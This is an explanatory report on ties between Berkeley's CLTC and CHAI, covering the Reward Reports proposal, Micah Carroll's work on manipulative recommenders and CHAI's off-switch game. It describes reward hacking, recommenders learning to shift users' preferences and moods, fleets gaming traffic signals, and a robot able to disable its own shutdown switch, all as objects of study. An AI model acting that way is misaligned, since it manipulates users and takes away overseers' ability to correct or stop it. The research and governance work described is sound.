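No known public document records a formal agreement, joint programme or shared grant between CLTC and CHAI, though an unpublished one could exist. The contents list of CLTC's 2023 annual report includes a partnership with Cyversity, a cybersecurity nonprofit, but none with CHAI, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The closest thing to an institutional tie is in a 2022 CLTC white paper, whose authors thank both centres for "supporting previous stages of research". They don't specify the support, and each centre may have given it independently. The links are therefore best treated as personal ties.

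Most of the evidence about these people comes from the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is partly out of date. The dates it lists for former students cover the whole doctorate, not just their time at CHAI. Rohin Shah's entry, for instance, gives 2014–2020 but adds that Shah joined CHAI in the fourth year. So the dates for Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2015–2021) and Dan Hendrycks (2018–2022) don't show when either joined.

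### Thomas Krendl Gilbert's white paper for CLTC

Gilbert is the strongest link, because he belonged to CHAI and then co-wrote a substantial white paper for CLTC with Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert. He received his doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology in 2021. By February 2022, when CLTC published the paper, he was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech in New York, according to the paper's author biographies. None of the four biographies lists a post at CLTC or CHAI, but the thanks to CHAI suggest that the research began while Gilbert was still there.

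Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, examine reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One of their examples is a video app. The program observes what a user has watched and skipped, then picks the next video. The rule that turns observations into choices is called a policy. The designer doesn't write this rule, but chooses a reward, such as total time watched, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

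r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H,

where r_t is the reward at step t, H is the horizon (how many steps ahead the program plans) and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a minute watched ten videos from now counts for about a third as much as a minute watched now. If γ is 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths as much, so the program earns far more by influencing what the user will want to watch later.

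An ordinary prediction model might estimate how long someone will watch a video. A reinforcement learning system also chooses the video, and so affects the data it will learn from next. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, using a thermostat as an example. In control feedback, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off by a fixed rule. In behavioural feedback, a smart thermostat revises the rule based on the results, for example by changing how quickly it turns the furnace on. Exogenous feedback happens outside the system as designed. Once many homes have smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable home and the load on the electricity grid may change. Tests before release are likely to miss this last kind, because it appears only after many people use the system.

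The authors then pair four design choices with four risks.

| Design choice | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Information flows between people or settings where it doesn't belong | A recommender with a longer horizon draws on the behaviour of video makers as well as viewers |
| What counts as reward | Reward hacking, or earning reward in a way nobody wanted | A program rewarded for being close to a goal goes around a maze instead of through it |
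| Which information the system ignores | Regulatory capture, as public bodies adapt to the system | Self-driving cars ignore hand gestures, and the city redesigns its roads to suit them |
| Whether several systems learn together | Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once others respond to it | Trading programs react to one another and set off the "flash crash" of 2010 |

The pairs match less closely than they seem to. Goodhart's law doesn't require several learning systems, as the paper's clickbait example shows. Once a site ranks posts by predicted clicks, people write headlines to attract clicks, and clicks become a worse sign of quality. "Regulatory capture" normally means that an agency serves the industry it should supervise, but the paper extends the term to a company whose choice of sensors in effect decides who can use a public road. That problem is real, but a reader who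 knows only the usual meaning could miss it.

### What a Reward Report records

To manage these risks, Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep a "Reward Report" on each system, stating what the system optimises and why, and update it after the system's release. The report would supplement model cards, which describe a trained model and its recommended uses, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The white paper lists the report's six parts but doesn't include a completed report. The video app example shows roughly what those parts would contain.

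The first part, on system details, would name the company, a contact and the dates of use. Under "optimization intent", the company would state that the app maximises watch time, explain why it chose this measure, and list anything it monitors but doesn't reward, such as differences between groups of users. The "institutional interface" part would cover the people affected, including those who make the videos, and whether they can contest a decision. Under "implementation", engineers would explain how they measure watch time and how often they retrain the system. The evaluation part would give test results and discuss whether simulated viewers behave enough like real ones for the results to be informative. The last part, on maintenance, would set review dates, list events that trigger an earlier review, and include a log of changes. If the company found that its reward favoured outrage, it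 would record the finding, the new reward and the reason for the change.

Such a log could matter in court. The authors connect control feedback with antitrust law, behavioural feedback with liability, and exogenous feedback with administrative law, which governs public agencies. Liability is the clearest case. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. The designers may have failed to document this behaviour, the city may have approved the fleet despite a documented warning, or the fleet's managers may have hidden the warning from the city. Dated reports would help a court determine which of these happened.

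The same feature gives companies a reason to write vague reports. Writing down a risk shows that the company could foresee it, which makes a negligence claim easier to win. The authors want regulators to build the reports into certification, which would reduce this problem if regulators rejected vague reports. The workload is also a problem. The authors want designers to catalogue a system's possible behaviours fully before release, but they call it unrealistic to expect practitioners to set out every way of expressing a reward function.

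### What became of the proposal

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same four authors and Aaron Snoswell, first appeared in April 2022. It extends the idea to any system that its developers keep updating, including language models. For a language model, the conversation can take the place of the app's viewing history, each reply is an action, and a user's thumbs up or down is a reward. None of the five lists CLTC or CHAI as an affiliation, so the project had left both centres by then.

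A 2023 version includes completed reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta designed BlenderBot 3 to improve through user feedback and had already published model cards for the underlying language model. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers to turn this material into a Reward Report. This work raised further questions, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

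The authors also set up a public repository where others could contribute reports. The proposal got as far as worked examples and some cooperation from one large company. This doesn't show that companies now keep such reports routinely, and neither paper names a regulator that requires them. The white paper also suggested that NIST could refer to Reward Reports in its AI RMF, which NIST was still drafting. This is the closest the white paper comes to the AI Security Initiative's own work on the framework.

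### Micah Carroll's research on manipulation

Micah Carroll is the clearest case of someone in CHAI and a CLTC programme at the same time. He began his doctorate under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell in autumn 2020 and was a fellow of CLTC's AI Policy Hub in 2022–23. CHAI still lists him as a current student, but according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is on leave from Berkeley and works on OpenAI's safety team.

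Carroll's fellowship research concerned recommender systems that manipulate their users. A system can maximise long-term watch time by finding videos a user already likes, or by changing the user into someone who is easier to keep watching. The algorithm may arrive at the second method through trial and error, without anyone intending it. CITRIS describes a study by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which some recommenders tried to influence users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The researchers proposed that companies choose algorithms under which preferences develop more as they naturally would. It is hard to know what "naturally" means for someone whose recorded history comes from years of using a recommender.

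The white paper, which acknowledges Carroll's comments, suggests that a regulator could approach the problem by asking how far ahead a recommender plans, which a Reward Report would record. Simpler "bandit" algorithms, according to the paper, try out different recommendations but don't plan how to change the user over time. They can still optimize for a bad reward, but they can't manipulate people through a long sequence of videos.

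The Hub gave Carroll a year to draw policy recommendations from research that had begun at CHAI before the Hub opened. The white paper, published months before the first fellows started, cites a 2021 paper on preference shifts by the same four researchers. CHAI's page also describes an internship in which Davis Foote worked with Carroll on manipulation by recommender systems.

Carroll's publication list includes *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, from 2023, and a 2024 paper with Foote, Russell, Dragan and Anand Siththaranjan on "changing and influenceable" reward functions. The 2024 paper concerns the more general question of whether an AI system that can alter what a person wants should serve the person's earlier wishes or the later ones. The list doesn't include acknowledgements, so it doesn't establish whether any of the papers credits the Hub. The 2023 paper is more likely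 to do so, based on timing alone.

### Nonnecke and the reviewers

CHAI lists Brandie Nonnecke as an affiliate, without dates, and still describes her as co-director of the Hub. No second source confirms the affiliation, and it may have ended when she left Berkeley in 2025. It was probably loose, since CHAI's other affiliates include professors in Brussels and Paris, the writer Brian Christian and a former California Supreme Court judge. Nonnecke ran the CITRIS side of the Hub, so her affiliation connects CHAI more directly with the CITRIS Policy Lab than with CLTC.

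The links are weaker still for three people whom Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke thank for comments on *Actionable Guidance*. Caroline Jeanmaire ran CHAI's partnerships from 2019 to 2021 and had left before the paper appeared in June 2022. Rosie Campbell is a former assistant director of CHAI, now listed as an affiliate. Her entry on CHAI's page gives no dates for either role and names two current employers, Eleos AI Research in the heading and OpenAI in the text. Andrew Critch is a part-time research scientist at CHAI but spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI. CHAI's page is the only evidence that any of the three held a post there, and it doesn't establish whether Campbell or Critch held one in 2022.

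Critch is also connected to this work through two outside organisations he supports: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, where Barrett had a second job, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helped pay for version 1.1 of the Profile. These connections may matter more than comments on a draft, but they do not involve CHAI as a centre.

People at CLTC also commented on Gilbert's work. The white paper thanks Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke, along with Carroll and Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student who had moved to MIT. In early 2022, some of the same people were evidently reading drafts from both CLTC and CHAI.

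### Two approaches to a badly chosen goal

CHAI works mainly on the design of AI systems, while the Initiative works mainly on how organisations manage them. An outside summary, Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, says the Initiative studies AI's effects on global security, from automated cyberattacks to disinformation. The white paper and Carroll's research connect the two centres' interests because both concern systems that effectively pursue the wrong goal.

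CHAI's usual response is to make the system less certain of its goal. In the "off-switch game", a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and his advisers, a robot can disable its own off switch. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to a person. If the robot acts at once, the average result is +1. If it waits, and the person knows which case applies and stops the bad one, the average is +5. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, as long as it is uncertain and the person judges well. If the robot were sure the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

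Gilbert and colleagues start from the organisation that runs the system. They discuss "inverse reward design", a method by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others in which a system tries to learn what its designer wanted instead of taking the stated reward literally. They accept that this helps, but note that the designer is only one of the people affected. Drivers, pedestrians and a car company may want different things, and a better estimate of the company's wishes won't settle the dispute. They propose documenting the choice of goal so that others can challenge it. For BlenderBot 3, this meant asking who could shut the chatbot down and on what grounds, whereas that person's authority is a premise of the off-switch game.

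A company could use both approaches. CHAI also does some policy work. Brian Judge, a political scientist, studies AI governance there, and Mark Nitzberg has supervised an intern building a tracker of AI policy. CHAI does not name a partner at the Initiative for either project.
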